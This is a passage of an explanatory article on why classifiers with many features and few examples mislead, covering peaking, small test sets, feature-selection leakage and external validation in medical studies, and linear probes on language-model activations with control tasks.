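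Hughes divided the possible results of a measurement into cells. Five yes-or-no features, for example, produce 32 cells. The classifier counts how often each class occurs in each cell of the training set and uses these frequencies to choose which class to predict for that cell. Hughes calculated the average accuracy over all possible problems, treating every set of cell probabilities as equally likely.

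For two equally common classes, the lowest average error Duin lists for 100 training examples is 28.4 per cent, reached with 8 cells. For 1,000 examples, it is 26.1 per cent, reached with 23 cells. Even 1,000 examples would therefore not justify using five yes-or-no features, which produce 32 cells. Hughes realised how strange this looks beside real problems, where ten measurements with ten possible values each produce ten billion cells, and suggested reducing such measurements to a few combined values before using the examples to work out a classification rule (original paper reprinted in Agrawala, 1977, *Machine Recognition of Patterns*).

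Simple classifiers fail on new points partly because having more cells leaves more of them empty, without training examples. In Duin's example, each of two classes is spread evenly over its own half of the cells, so the Bayes error is zero. If the classifier assigns every empty cell to the first class, its expected error is ½(1 − 2/k)^r, where k is the number of cells and r is the number of training examples per class. With 20 examples per class, the error is zero for two cells, 14 per cent for 32 cells and 48 per cent for 1,000 cells.

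One objection to Hughes's analysis was that when one class made up 80 per cent of cases, the calculated accuracy could fall below the 80 per cent achieved by always predicting that class. In a 1969 comment that Agrawala also reprints, Abend and Harley traced this to the way Hughes estimated the probabilities. If r of a class's s training examples fall in one of k cells, Hughes used r/s. The correct estimate under Hughes's own assumptions is (r + 1)/(s + k), which is above zero even for an empty cell. With this estimate, accuracy no longer falls below 80 per cent, but the peak remains. Abend and Harley accepted that the peak was real but expected it to occur at a much higher number of cells in practice.

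Van Campenhout (1978), in *On the Peaking of the Hughes Mean Recognition Accuracy*, raised the more serious objection that Hughes had compared statistically incomparable models. Adding a feature shouldn't change the probabilities of the features we already have, but in Hughes's model it does (37steps, *Hughes phenomenon*).

With two cells, if every set of probabilities is equally likely, the share of a class in the first cell is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If a new feature splits each cell in two, and we again treat every set of four probabilities as equally likely, the share in the original first cell is more often near one half, so the classes tend to differ less on the original measurement. The lowest possible error with that measurement alone rises from 33 to 37 per cent on average, although the measurement has not changed. Hughes's curves therefore mix the effect of adding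 cells with a change in the problems themselves.

Duin proved that the average error doesn't have to peak as features are added. If we know how the problems are distributed and use the best possible classifier for that distribution, a new feature can't increase the average error, because the classifier can give it a weight of zero. Duin attributes peaking to bad features and bad estimates. But the proof assumes we know the distribution, and researchers usually face one problem without knowing which distribution it came from.

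### Trunk's example

*A Problem of Dimensionality* (Trunk, 1979) shows with an example that peaking can occur. As features are added, the error in this example tends to zero if we know the class averages, but to one half if we have to estimate them.

37steps' *Trunk's example* describes two classes whose features are independent and have a variance of 1. The class averages are +1 and −1 in the first feature, +1/√2 and −1/√2 in the second, and +1/√i and −1/√i in the i-th. Every feature helps separate the classes, but each helps less than the one before.

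We can work out both results with the formulas for the nearest-mean classifier. The squared distance m² from each centre to the midpoint is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/d. This sum grows without limit, so if we know the averages, the error Φ(−m) tends to zero. But the sum grows only about as fast as the logarithm of d, while the noise term d/n grows in proportion to d. If we estimate the averages, the noise eventually dominates and the error tends to one half. With 50 training examples, the results are as follows:

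| Features | Error with known averages | Error with estimated averages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.4% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 7.7% |
| 10,000 | 0.09% | 25% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.007% | 46% |

The lowest error with estimated averages is about 2.6 per cent, at roughly 80 features. Every later feature contains information about the class, but using it adds more noise than signal.

37steps ran the example with 25 training examples per class and three classifiers. The nearest-mean classifier beat both Fisher's discriminant and a linear support vector machine at every number of features. 37steps attributes this to the classes differing only in their averages, so the other two methods are more powerful than the problem requires and fit accidental patterns in the training set. The error of Fisher's discriminant also peaked sharply at exactly 50 features, where the number of features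 equals the number of examples. The piling classifier in version B also does worst at this point.

According to 37steps, such clear peaking is probably uncommon in practice, because it depends on adding the features in order of decreasing usefulness, as Trunk's example does. A researcher who knew this order would give the later features less weight, and the peak would disappear. When 37steps added the first 1,000 features in random order, the average error no longer rose.

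Our formula gives the same result. In random order, m² and the noise term d/n both grow roughly in proportion to the number of features used so far. The ratio that determines the test error then grows with the square root of that number, so the error keeps falling. But with all 1,000 features, the error is still 7.7 per cent in any order, about three times the lowest value in the original order. A graph without a peak therefore doesn't show that the noise features are harmless.

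### A hyperplane in the wrong place

The orientation of a hyperplane depends on its weights, and its position depends on the offset. A classifier can get the weights roughly right and still fail because the offset is wrong.

Suppose the 50 training patients in version B are 40 healthy and 10 ill. An average over fewer patients is noisier. With 1,000 features, the noise puts the average of the ill patients at a squared distance of about 100 from their true centre, compared with 25 for the healthy patients. The squared distance between the true centres is 16, so a new ill patient should be nearer to the ill average by that amount, but the extra noise of 75 outweighs this. The nearest-mean classifier still classifies all 50 training patients correctly, but according to Fan and Fan's general formula, it misclassifies about 99 per cent of new ill patients and hardly any new healthy ones.

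A single bad training example can have a similar effect on a support vector machine. Nakayama (2026), in *Outliers and the Hard-Margin Linear SVM in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings*, studied the hard-margin version, which has to classify every training example correctly. The analysis keeps the number of examples fixed while the number of features grows. Without outliers, the examples in each class end up with equal influence on the hyperplane, so the weights become proportional to the difference between the class averages, as in the nearest-mean classifier.

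Nakayama then added outliers labelled as class 2. Their effect depends on their "effective distance" from the midpoint between the classes, a measure that includes both the position of their centre and their random variation. The most distant outliers do the least harm.

One experiment used 20,000 features and ten ordinary examples per class. The class centres were about 55 standard deviations apart, so the problem was extremely easy. With one outlier labelled class 2 at an effective distance of about 53 units, the classifier made no errors on new examples. At 42 units it misclassified 2 per cent of class 1, and at 32 units 95 per cent, but it never misclassified class 2.

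The classifier has to give the outlier a score of at least 1. If the outlier is far from the midpoint, small weights in its direction are enough. If it is close, those weights would have to be large, which would reduce the margin, so the classifier can keep a larger margin by raising the offset instead. This shifts the hyperplane towards class 1. The training examples of class 1 stay on the correct side because their own noise contributed to the weights, but new examples don't have this advantage.

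However, the outlier in this experiment had unusually little noise. The noise in 20,000 features put an ordinary example about 144 units from the midpoint. Nakayama's formula implies that it would take more than 15 outliers with that much noise to cause the failure, in a class with only ten ordinary examples. A more plausible cause is a failed recording whose values are nearly all close to the overall average. The theory also assumes that outliers deviate in directions unrelated to the difference between the classes, so it doesn't cover ordinary patients with the wrong label, who deviate in exactly that direction.

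The offset error can also cancel out. When Nakayama added a matching outlier to class 1, the two outliers shifted the offset in opposite directions. The classifier then made no errors at any of the ten distances tested, although the margin still shrank. Nakayama suggests correcting the offset or limiting the influence of each training example, but did not test either remedy in these experiments.

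## Why small validation sets hide the failure

When a training set has more features than examples, a perfect training score is no evidence that a classifier works, so medical researchers test it on patients whose data wasn't used in training. This exposes a bad classifier if there are enough test patients, but many studies have too few, and some let information about the test patients leak into the training.

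### Held-out testing and cross-validation

The simplest test is to set some patients aside at the start, build the classifier on the others, and count its errors on the patients set aside. In *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data*, Simon (2003) insists that the test patients must stay completely inaccessible until the classifier is finished. Researchers can't use them to set the weights or choose the features, and Simon says people often overlook the rule about features.

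When there are only 50 patients, setting some aside for testing makes the classifier less accurate. In version B of the invented study, where the classes form two separate clouds, the nearest-mean classifier misclassifies about 21 per cent of new patients after training on all 50. If the researcher keeps 20 back for testing and trains on the other 30, the error rises to about 26 per cent.

*Cross-validation* avoids most of this loss. In ten-fold cross-validation, the researcher divides the 50 patients into ten groups of five, trains a classifier on nine groups and tests it on the tenth, then repeats this until each group has been the test group once. Each classifier learns from 45 patients, so the expected error in version B is about 22 per cent, close to the figure for all 50. Leave-one-out cross-validation tests one patient at a time, so it takes 50 rounds.

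The researcher throws away the classifiers from these rounds and trains a final one on all the patients. Simon points out that the cross-validated error therefore describes the method of building classifiers, not any particular classifier.

### Luck on a small test set

A classifier that tosses a coin is right half the time in the long run. On 20 test patients, though, it has about a 6 per cent chance of getting at least 14 right, which is 70 per cent accuracy or better. If a researcher tries 48 such classifiers and their results are independent, there is a 94 per cent chance that at least one reaches 70 per cent accuracy.

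| Test patients | Standard error | One coin-toss classifier reaches 70% | Best of 48 reaches 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11 points | 6% | 94% |
| 30 | 9 points | 2% | 65% |
| 50 | 7 points | 0.3% | 15% |
| 100 | 5 points | 0.004% | 0.2% |

The standard error is the typical distance between the score and the true accuracy. It equals √(p(1 − p)/k), where p is the true accuracy and k is the number of test patients, so halving it takes four times as many patients.

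A small test set can also make a good classifier look worse than it is. The classifier trained on 30 patients in version B has a true accuracy of about 74 per cent, but on 20 test patients it would score below 70 per cent about a quarter of the time.

Researchers usually try variations of the same method on the same patients, so their attempts are rarely independent. The 94 per cent is too high for most studies, but the effect is still large. Varoquaux (*Cross-validation failure*, 2017) took brain scans of a person looking at faces and places and swapped the labels in every other session, so that the scans could no longer predict them. He then ran almost 50 standard combinations of classifier, feature selection and smoothing. With all 12 sessions, the cross-validated scores lay between 44 and 52 per cent. The best score rose to 57 per cent with six sessions and 71 per cent with four.

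Cross-validation uses every patient for testing, but its scores are less reliable than scores from the same number of independent tests. Varoquaux compared cross-validated scores with accuracy on new data and found that, with 100 examples, 90 per cent of scores fell within about 10 percentage points of that accuracy. The binomial formula, which assumes independent tests of a fixed classifier, gives a margin of about 7 points. The 642 neuroimaging studies he collected had a median sample size of 89.

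Researchers often estimate the uncertainty from how much the score varies between folds. This makes the error bars too narrow, because the training sets overlap and the results are not independent. In Varoquaux's simulations, the error bars were at best about 0.7 times the correct width.

### One classifier, many test sets

Flint, Cearns and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of luck in *Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression*. They used data from a competition in which 49 teams tried to tell apart people with major depression and healthy people using brain scans. The teams reached 60 to 65 per cent accuracy on a large independent test set, while many smaller studies had reported 80 per cent or more.

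Flint and colleagues trained one linear support vector machine on 1,254 people with 58,255 features each, or about 46 features per person. Its accuracy was about 61 per cent. They drew random test sets of different sizes from 300 other people, with 1,000 sets of each size. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 79 per cent in test sets of 100 people and from 35 to 95 per cent in test sets of 20. The classifier was the same throughout, so the whole spread came from which people were in the test set.

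Flint and colleagues used 48 pipelines, meaning combinations of classifier and data preparation, in a check separate from the analysis that produced these ranges, and it showed the same pattern. Berisha and colleagues mistakenly attribute the ranges to the 48 pipelines.

The chance of scoring 70 per cent or more was 30 per cent with 20 test patients and 13 per cent with 100. The second figure is much higher than the 4 per cent or so that the binomial formula gives for a classifier with a true accuracy of 61 per cent. A likely reason is that the 300 people happened to be slightly easier to classify than average. Both ranges are centred on 65 per cent rather than 61, and a score on 300 people has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so chance could explain the difference.

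Flint and colleagues also varied the size of the training set while still testing every classifier on 300 people. Classifiers trained on 20 people scored between 32 and 69 per cent, and those trained on 100 scored between 51 and 70 per cent. A small training set made bad results more likely but didn't produce misleadingly good ones. Flint and colleagues therefore advise researchers to test a promising classifier on many more people rather than discard it because its training set was small.

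A dummy classifier that ignored the scans and guessed according to how common each class was gave the same pattern. Berisha and colleagues attribute the unstable scores to blind spots, the regions of feature space without examples, which differ from sample to sample. Blind spots can add to the variation, but the dummy classifier shows that scores can be unstable without them. The standard error of a test on separate patients depends on the number of patients, not the number of features.

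The number of features still matters indirectly. With 1,000 features and 50 patients, the training error is uninformative, so the test score is the only evidence that a classifier works. More features also give researchers more combinations to try, and so more chances of a lucky score.

### Choosing features with the test patients' help

Luck is as likely to lower a score as to raise it, but *leakage* usually raises it. Leakage occurs when information about the test patients influences the classifier before the test.

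The most common form involves feature selection. Suppose the researcher in version A, where a coin toss decides each label, compares the averages of the ill and healthy groups on all 1,000 features and keeps the ten with the largest differences. The features are pure noise, but the group averages will differ by about 0.8 standard deviations on each of these ten. If the researcher then cross-validates a nearest-mean classifier on them, it will appear to be about 88 per cent accurate, or about 99 per cent with the best 100 features. On new patients, both classifiers are right half the time.

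The cross-validation looks more careful than it is, because the researcher leaves each patient out when computing the weights but not when choosing the features. If an ill patient happens to have a high value in some feature, that value raises the average of the ill group and makes the researcher more likely to keep the feature. The same value then helps the classifier label that patient correctly.

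Simon, Radmacher and colleagues warned cancer researchers about such errors in *Pitfalls in the Use of DNA Microarray Data* (2003), and Simon's review describes a simulation of the problem in which each data set had 20 patients and 6,000 genes. There was no real difference between the two classes, so an unbiased test should misclassify about ten patients.

Testing the classifier on its own training data gave no errors in 98.2 per cent of the data sets. Cross-validating after choosing the genes on all 20 patients still gave no errors in 90.2 per cent. Repeating the gene selection inside each round of cross-validation raised the median number of errors to 11.

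Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, found the same problem in real measurements. One of their data sets covered 2,000 genes in 62 colon samples, 40 from tumours and 22 from normal tissue. They shuffled the labels 20 times and each time used a support vector machine to select genes. With 128 genes, the average cross-validation error was close to zero when they selected the genes using all the samples, but between 40 and 45 per cent when they repeated the selection on the training samples in each fold.

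We should expect this error rate from shuffled labels, even though it is below 50 per cent, because the classes were unequal. A rule that called every sample a tumour would have been wrong only 35 per cent of the time.

With the true labels, the bias was smaller but still important. Earlier researchers had reported that Fisher's linear discriminant needed only two or three genes to classify these samples with at least 90 per cent accuracy. Ambroise and McLachlan reproduced an error of 6.5 per cent with three genes when they ignored the selection bias. When they corrected for it, the error was about 15 per cent, even with more genes. For a set of 72 leukaemia samples, the corresponding errors were zero and about 5 per cent. Leakage exaggerated the accuracy in both cases, but the genes did carry information about the classes.

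Simon also gives an example from a published breast cancer study, which tried to predict from gene measurements whether the disease would spread within five years. Among 44 patients who stayed free of disease, the improperly validated classifier made 12 errors and the properly validated one made 18. The figure of 18 appeared only in online supplementary material.

### Which leaks matter most

In *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* (2019), Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues compared several ways of testing a classifier on pure noise. They generated 50 features for between 20 and 1,000 examples, reduced the features to a smaller set, and tuned the classifier's settings. They repeated the whole procedure 50 times at each sample size.

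When Vabalas and colleagues selected features and tuned settings on all the data before cross-validating, the scores were well above 50 per cent for small samples and still too high with 1,000 examples. They call this procedure "K-fold CV", which is a little misleading, because dividing the data into folds causes no bias if feature selection and tuning happen inside the folds.

When they also tested the two kinds of leak separately, selecting features on all the data caused much more of the bias than tuning on all the data. They note that tuning could matter more in studies that rely less on feature selection. In a small demonstration with ten points and two features, a flexible classifier scored 81 per cent on two validation points when it had also trained on them, and 50 per cent when it hadn't.

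The bias increased with the feature-to-example ratio, which ranged from one third to 20, because a longer list of noise features contains closer chance matches to the labels. Leakage therefore causes the most bias when features far outnumber examples, which is also when a perfect training score is least informative.

The improper procedure also does more damage when the true signal is weak. In another simulation, ten of the 50 features differed between the classes by half a standard deviation. Properly tested classifiers improved with sample size and levelled off at about 77 per cent accuracy, close to the 78.5 per cent that the best possible rule would reach. With fewer than 60 examples, the improper procedure gave many perfect scores, so its apparent accuracy was highest when the classifiers were worst. Even so, the gap between the proper and improper scores was smaller than with pure noise.

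*Multimodal Machine Learning Approaches to Detect Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder (ADHD)*, a 2026 review, found that researchers still often make this mistake, selecting features on the full data set before dividing it. Most of the studies had fewer than 100 participants.

### Nested cross-validation

The remedy is to repeat, within each round, every step that uses the labels. In *nested cross-validation*, an outer loop holds patients back for testing, and an inner loop makes all the choices using only the remaining patients.

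For version A, the researcher sets aside five of the 50 patients and ranks the 1,000 features on the other 45. To decide how many features to keep, the researcher cross-validates within the 45, repeating the ranking in each inner round. The finished classifier then labels the five held-out patients. After ten such rounds, the expected accuracy is 50 per cent, as it should be.

The rounds will usually select different features. Ambroise and McLachlan warn that when there are thousands of genes, the list chosen in one round may share only a few genes with the list chosen on the full data. This doesn't invalidate the error estimate, which is for the whole procedure, but it is a reason not to treat the selected genes as causes of the disease.

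Nested cross-validation removes the bias from an error estimate, but the estimate can still be far off by chance when there are few patients. In the simulation that Simon describes, the properly validated classifiers made anywhere from 0 to 20 errors on 20 patients, so at least one got a perfect score on pure noise. Even with 50 patients, the measured accuracy of a classifier that guesses at random has a standard error of at least 7 percentage points.

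Nested cross-validation also can't correct for choices made outside the loop. If a researcher runs it with 48 pipelines and publishes the best result, the published score is biased even though each of the 48 scores was unbiased on its own. Berisha and colleagues add that the same bias can arise over several years when many groups use the same public data set, because each group builds on what worked for the others.

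Finally, every patient in every fold comes from the same study. If that study recruited no patients with a particular form of the disease, cross-validation can't detect the classifier's errors on them.

### Why larger studies report lower accuracy

In published research, larger studies tend to report lower classification accuracy. This is unexpected, because a larger training set should make a classifier better and a larger test set should only make its score more precise. Berisha and colleagues plotted 51 classifiers that detect Alzheimer's disease or other cognitive impairment from speech, and found that accuracy fell as the number of participants rose. Arbabshirani and colleagues surveyed over 200 neuroimaging studies and found the same trend across several brain disorders, although Vabalas and colleagues note that the survey gave no statistical measure of the trend.

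Vabalas and colleagues collected 55 studies that used machine learning to identify autism, with a median of 80 participants. Smaller studies tended to report higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. The correlation was −0.64 among the brain imaging studies alone, so the trend didn't arise just from mixing different kinds of data.

Other reviews found weaker relationships between sample size and accuracy. *Deep learning applications for the classification of psychiatric disorders using neuroimaging data* (2021) gives a correlation of −0.32 across all its studies, but −0.42 for autism and practically zero for schizophrenia. *Machine Learning for Parkinson’s Disease Biomarkers* (2026) gives −0.22 for 209 results, but among its studies that used brain imaging, accuracy was slightly higher in larger samples.

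Selective publication could produce such a trend even if every classifier were equally good. Suppose that all studies of an illness have a true accuracy of 60 per cent, and journals accept only results that beat guessing at the 5 per cent significance level. With 20 test patients, a study needs at least 15 correct answers. About one study in eight achieves this, and the average accuracy of those studies is 78 per cent. With 100 test patients, 59 correct answers are enough, and the published average is about 63 per cent. With 500, journals publish nearly every study, and the average is 60 per cent.

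Flint et al. and Berisha et al. both favour this explanation, with leakage as a contributing cause. Leakage would also produce this trend, because it inflates results in small studies more than in large ones.

In the schizophrenia studies examined in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders* (Schnack and Kahn, 2016), small samples could give accuracies of 90 per cent or more, while the highest accuracy in studies with over 150 people per group was below 70 per cent. Schnack and Kahn suggest that this is because a small study can recruit similar patients from one area using strict criteria, while a large one has to accept patients with different symptoms, medication and histories. A classifier for a more varied group can only use the brain changes that most of its patients share. On this view, the high scores are correct, but only for the narrow groups that the small studies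 recruited.

Schnack and Kahn also calculated that cross-validated accuracy drops by only about 3 percentage points when a sample consists of two equal subgroups that share half of their distinguishing features. Such variety would have to be much greater to explain a fall from 90 to 70 per cent on its own, though they show that more subgroups produce a larger drop.

Flint and colleagues object that variety among patients can't explain their results, because they drew small and large samples at random from the same people. They are right, and their dummy classifier didn't use any patient characteristics. But their experiment shows only that luck alone can produce very high scores in small samples. It can't show whether real small studies also recruit more uniform patients, because it drew its samples at random from a varied group.

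Comparisons that could settle the matter are rare. Varoquaux cites one study in which pooling data from several sites improved autism detection, even though the condition varies widely. *Magnetic resonance imaging for individual prediction of treatment response* (2021), a review of attempts to predict response to depression treatment, also found lower accuracy in larger studies. Its statistical tests couldn't distinguish publication bias from the effect of more varied patients in larger studies, but a search of unpublished literature found no sign of publication bias.

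In the Parkinson's review, the correlation between sample size and accuracy was −0.38 among studies that relied mainly on internal cross-validation, but −0.01 among those with a single held-out test set. If varied patients were the main cause of the negative correlation, it should appear in both groups. Luck combined with selective publication should affect held-out tests at least as much, because they use only part of the sample for testing. Leakage fits better, since cross-validation gives researchers more opportunities to use the test patients' data when choosing features or settings. But the two groups of studies may also differ in other ways, and sample size, type of data and validation method together explained only 13 per cent of the variation in accuracy.

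All three causes probably contribute, in proportions that vary by field. Experiments where the right answer was known have demonstrated leakage and luck, but the evidence for more varied patients is mostly indirect. Whichever cause is at work, a reader shouldn't expect 90 per cent accuracy from a study of 40 people to hold for patients in general.

### Does Watson for Oncology support the point?

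Berisha and colleagues cite IBM's Watson for Oncology as a notable example of a high-dimensional model that failed to generalise. They write that IBM trained it on historical patient data. Their source, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), confirms that there were few training cases but describes them differently.

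According to the internal documents that STAT obtained, the cases were "synthetic", meaning that doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had invented the patients. One or two doctors for each type of cancer supplied the recommended treatments, which sometimes differed from national guidelines. The hospital told STAT that developers first used historical cases, but that IBM later judged the synthetic ones more suitable.

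A program that learns one doctor's preferences can give bad advice however many cases it sees. Sparse data may also have contributed, since the documents criticise the small number of cases, a number IBM chose without consulting statisticians. But STAT does not report a high validation score that later fell sharply in new patients. It reports instead that IBM's studies compared Watson's recommendations with those of oncologists, and that an internal presentation said the studies' design made negative findings unlikely.

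IBM told Fortune (2018) that the story was not "an accurate or timely representation" of the product. Even if STAT's account is correct, Watson is a better example of poor training cases and weak evaluation than of a classifier with too many features.

### Testing in other hospitals

*External validation*, which tests a finished classifier on patients from a different hospital or study, gives more direct evidence but is still uncommon. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease* (2026) found that about 95 per cent of the studies it reviewed used only internal validation, and about 4 per cent tested their classifier on an independent group. *Structural and Functional Neuroimaging Biomarkers as Predictors of Psychosis Conversion* found only one externally validated study. Reported accuracies in that field were 80 to 91 per cent, often with more than 100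 features per person.

Recent studies that did test externally report different drops in performance. Most measure performance by the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Human papillomavirus (HPV) prediction for oropharyngeal cancer based on CT* (2025) describes a failed attempt to tell from scans whether throat tumours were related to HPV. Several models did notably worse on a second data set, where the three methods compared had AUCs of 0.55, 0.58 and 0.70 and accuracies between 47 and 52 per cent.

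*Performance of Machine Learning Models for Predicting Occult Nodal Metastasis* (2026), a review of models that predict the hidden spread of mouth cancer, also found that internal results were systematically better than external ones in studies that tested both ways. The external results were still good, with AUCs between 0.81 and 0.92.

Two other reviews found little or no drop. *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas* (2026), which covers attempts to identify a brain tumour mutation from scans, reports a combined AUC of 0.91 internally and 0.88 externally, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Imaging-based machine learning for the diagnosis and prognosis of uveal melanoma* (2026), on an eye cancer, describes three externally tested models. One improved from 0.86 to 0.93, and the other two changed by about 0.01 or less. At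 least one of these models used clinical information rather than thousands of image features, so the review is weak evidence about high-dimensional data.

These comparisons probably understate the problem, because researchers have more reason to externally test a classifier that already looks reliable. Pooled averages can also mislead if the internal and external figures come from different studies. In the Parkinson's review, studies with and without external evaluation had similar distributions of accuracy, but only 19 studies included external evaluation, while 233 did not. The review therefore gives more weight to changes within the same study.

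A drop in accuracy at a second hospital doesn't prove that the internal score was wrong, either. In Schnack and Kahn's model, accuracy falls from 85 per cent to about 70 per cent if the patients there share only half of the distinguishing features, even if the first test was fair. To distinguish this effect from leakage or luck, researchers would also have to test the classifier on new patients from the first hospital.

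External tests are also subject to luck. In a brain-imaging competition that Varoquaux examined, the organisers scored each schizophrenia classifier on two separate groups of 30 and 28 people. The differences between each classifier's two scores had a spread of around 15 points in either direction. A hospital that tests somebody else's classifier on 30 of its own patients can therefore get a much better or worse result than the classifier would get on a large group of similar patients.

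## Linear probes on the activations of language models

Researchers who study language models, the neural networks behind chatbots, often have thousands of measurements per example but only a few hundred labelled examples. Medical researchers have the same problem, but language-model researchers can write new test sentences whenever they like, so they can more easily find out why a classifier fails on new cases.

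### Turning sentences into labelled points

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by a long list of numbers. Each layer of the model in turn revises these lists using the surrounding text. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations*. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192 of them per token at every layer.

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier that uses a language model's activations as its features. To build one for truth, a researcher runs statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Berlin is the capital of France" through the model and records the activations at one layer, either for the last token or averaged over several tokens. Each statement becomes one example with 8,192 features. Logistic regression then finds the probe's weights, while the model stays unchanged. If the probe works on new statements,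 a weighted sum of the activations contains information about truth, or about something correlated with it.

The labelled sets are often small. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) uses ten sets for truthfulness and deception, the smallest with 371 examples. With 8,192 features, that set has about 22 features per example, about the same as the invented study of 50 patients. Other sets have about 600, 1,000 and 1,500 examples. By Cover's theorem, with this many features, up to about 16,000 randomly labelled examples are usually separable, so a probe should fit any of these sets perfectly, whatever the labels mean.

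### The separability check in RAPTOR

In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) checked how often real activations are separable. They paired each of six labelled data sets with each of a model's 28 layers, giving 168 combinations, and standardised the features. For each combination, they trained a linear support vector machine with three increasingly heavy penalties on training errors. They counted the combination as separable if any of the three gave zero training errors.

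This happened in 152 of the 168 cases, or 90.5 per cent. The count ranged from 22 of 28 layers for CounterFact, a set of true and altered facts, to all 28 for coinflip. The coinflip labels are answers to puzzles about whether a coin still shows heads after several people may have flipped it, so they aren't random. As a second check, Gao and colleagues ran the perceptron, an older algorithm that corrects its weights after each mistake. It separated 144 combinations within 2,000 passes through the data.

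They warn that the support vector machine often stopped before it converged, and they call the test a diagnostic signal, not a definitive certificate. Early stopping matters mainly for the 16 failures, because a longer search might have found a separating hyperplane for some of them. The true count could therefore be higher than 152. A hyperplane with no training errors shows that a set is separable, even if further training would have improved the margin.

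Gao and colleagues don't state which model they used for this check or how many examples each set contained. Two of the models in their main experiments, Gemma-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, have 3,072 and 3,584 activations per token in each of their 28 layers. For two of the data sets they cite *Exploring Concept Depth* (2024), which used 1,496 statements about cities, 6,000 claims about common knowledge, 4,000 CounterFact statements and 6,920 film reviews. If the check used data sets of these sizes and the 60 per cent training share of the main experiments, the largest training set had about 4,150 examples. Even with Gemma-7B's 3,072 activations, a linear probe could usually separate up to about 6,100 randomly labelled examples.

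On those assumptions, the 16 failures are more surprising than the 152 successes. The search may not have finished, or some layers may violate general position. Before the first layer, for example, the activations of the last token depend only on that token, so all sentences that end in a full stop have identical features and no hyperplane can separate the true ones from the false ones. Their features may still be nearly identical in the earliest layers.

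The main experiments show that separability is a poor predictor of accuracy on new examples. The table gives test accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B on the four data sets used in both parts of the study, averaged over five random splits of the data.

| Data set | Separable layers | Test accuracy, selected layer | Test accuracy, average layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 26 of 28 | 99.4% | 90.9% |
| Film reviews | 26 of 28 | 94.6% | 90.1% |
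| CounterFact | 22 of 28 | 81.5% | 71.3% |
| Common knowledge | 24 of 28 | 73.4% | 69.6% |

The cities and common-knowledge sets were separable at almost the same number of layers, yet a probe misclassified fewer than 1 in 100 new city statements and more than 1 in 4 new common-knowledge claims. The separability check may have used a different model, but this hardly affects the comparison, because accuracy on each set varied little across the six models tested.

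The choice of hyperplane also mattered. On the common-knowledge claims, logistic regression reached 73.4 per cent when Gao and colleagues tuned the regularisation strength on validation data, but only 65.6 per cent with a preset strength. The nearest-mean classifier reached 69.7 per cent, and it also beat the preset logistic regression on two of the other five data sets.

### Control tasks

A probe can score well either because the activations represent the property of interest or because the probe is flexible enough to learn the task from other information. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed training the same kind of probe on random labels and comparing the scores.

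In "Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks", Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to read each word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, from the activations of ELMo, a 2018 language model. For the *control task*, they assigned a random tag to every word in the vocabulary. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it kept that tag in every training and test sentence. These tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

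*Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe got 97.2 per cent of the real tags right and 71.2 per cent of the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3 and 92.8 per cent right, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the neural network could have achieved most of its score by memorising the vocabulary.

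Shrinking the neural network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its control accuracy to 80.6 per cent but barely affected its real accuracy. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity on this task, presumably because a probe needs fewer examples to learn a grammatical pattern than to memorise thousands of arbitrary tags. Dropout, a popular regularisation method that randomly switches off inputs during training, didn't reliably help.

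Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, at 97.2 against 96.6 per cent, but its selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to treating control accuracy as a measure of the probe's own capacity, because it also depends on the activations. Control accuracy dropped substantially when the same probes read activations from a model with random weights. Low control accuracy can therefore mean that words are hard to identify from the activations, rather than that the probe has little capacity.

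The original control task doesn't carry over directly to truth probes. Hewitt and Liang had nearly 40,000 training sentences, so examples greatly outnumbered features and common words kept recurring, whereas a set of 371 different statements has no repeated examples. A probe with 8,192 features fits random labels perfectly in training and gets about half of them right on new statements. These results would be the same whether the probe memorised noise or found a real pattern when trained on the true labels.

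*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on activations from different points in a model's written reasoning, to predict whether the model could recover the right answer from them. The model might succeed more often from later points, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position, which left the success rate at each position unchanged. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUC than these controls in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another.

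This control works because the researchers knew which misleading property to preserve. Ordinary random labels can't reveal such a property, because shuffling also breaks its connection with the labels. If all the true statements in a set were shorter than the false ones, for example, a probe that used only length would have excellent selectivity. *Excess Separability* (2026), which is about detecting whether a model has already seen the questions in a test, therefore requires a second control, the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. A probe's accuracy is evidence about the model only if it is higher than this classifier's.

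### Testing probes on other data sets

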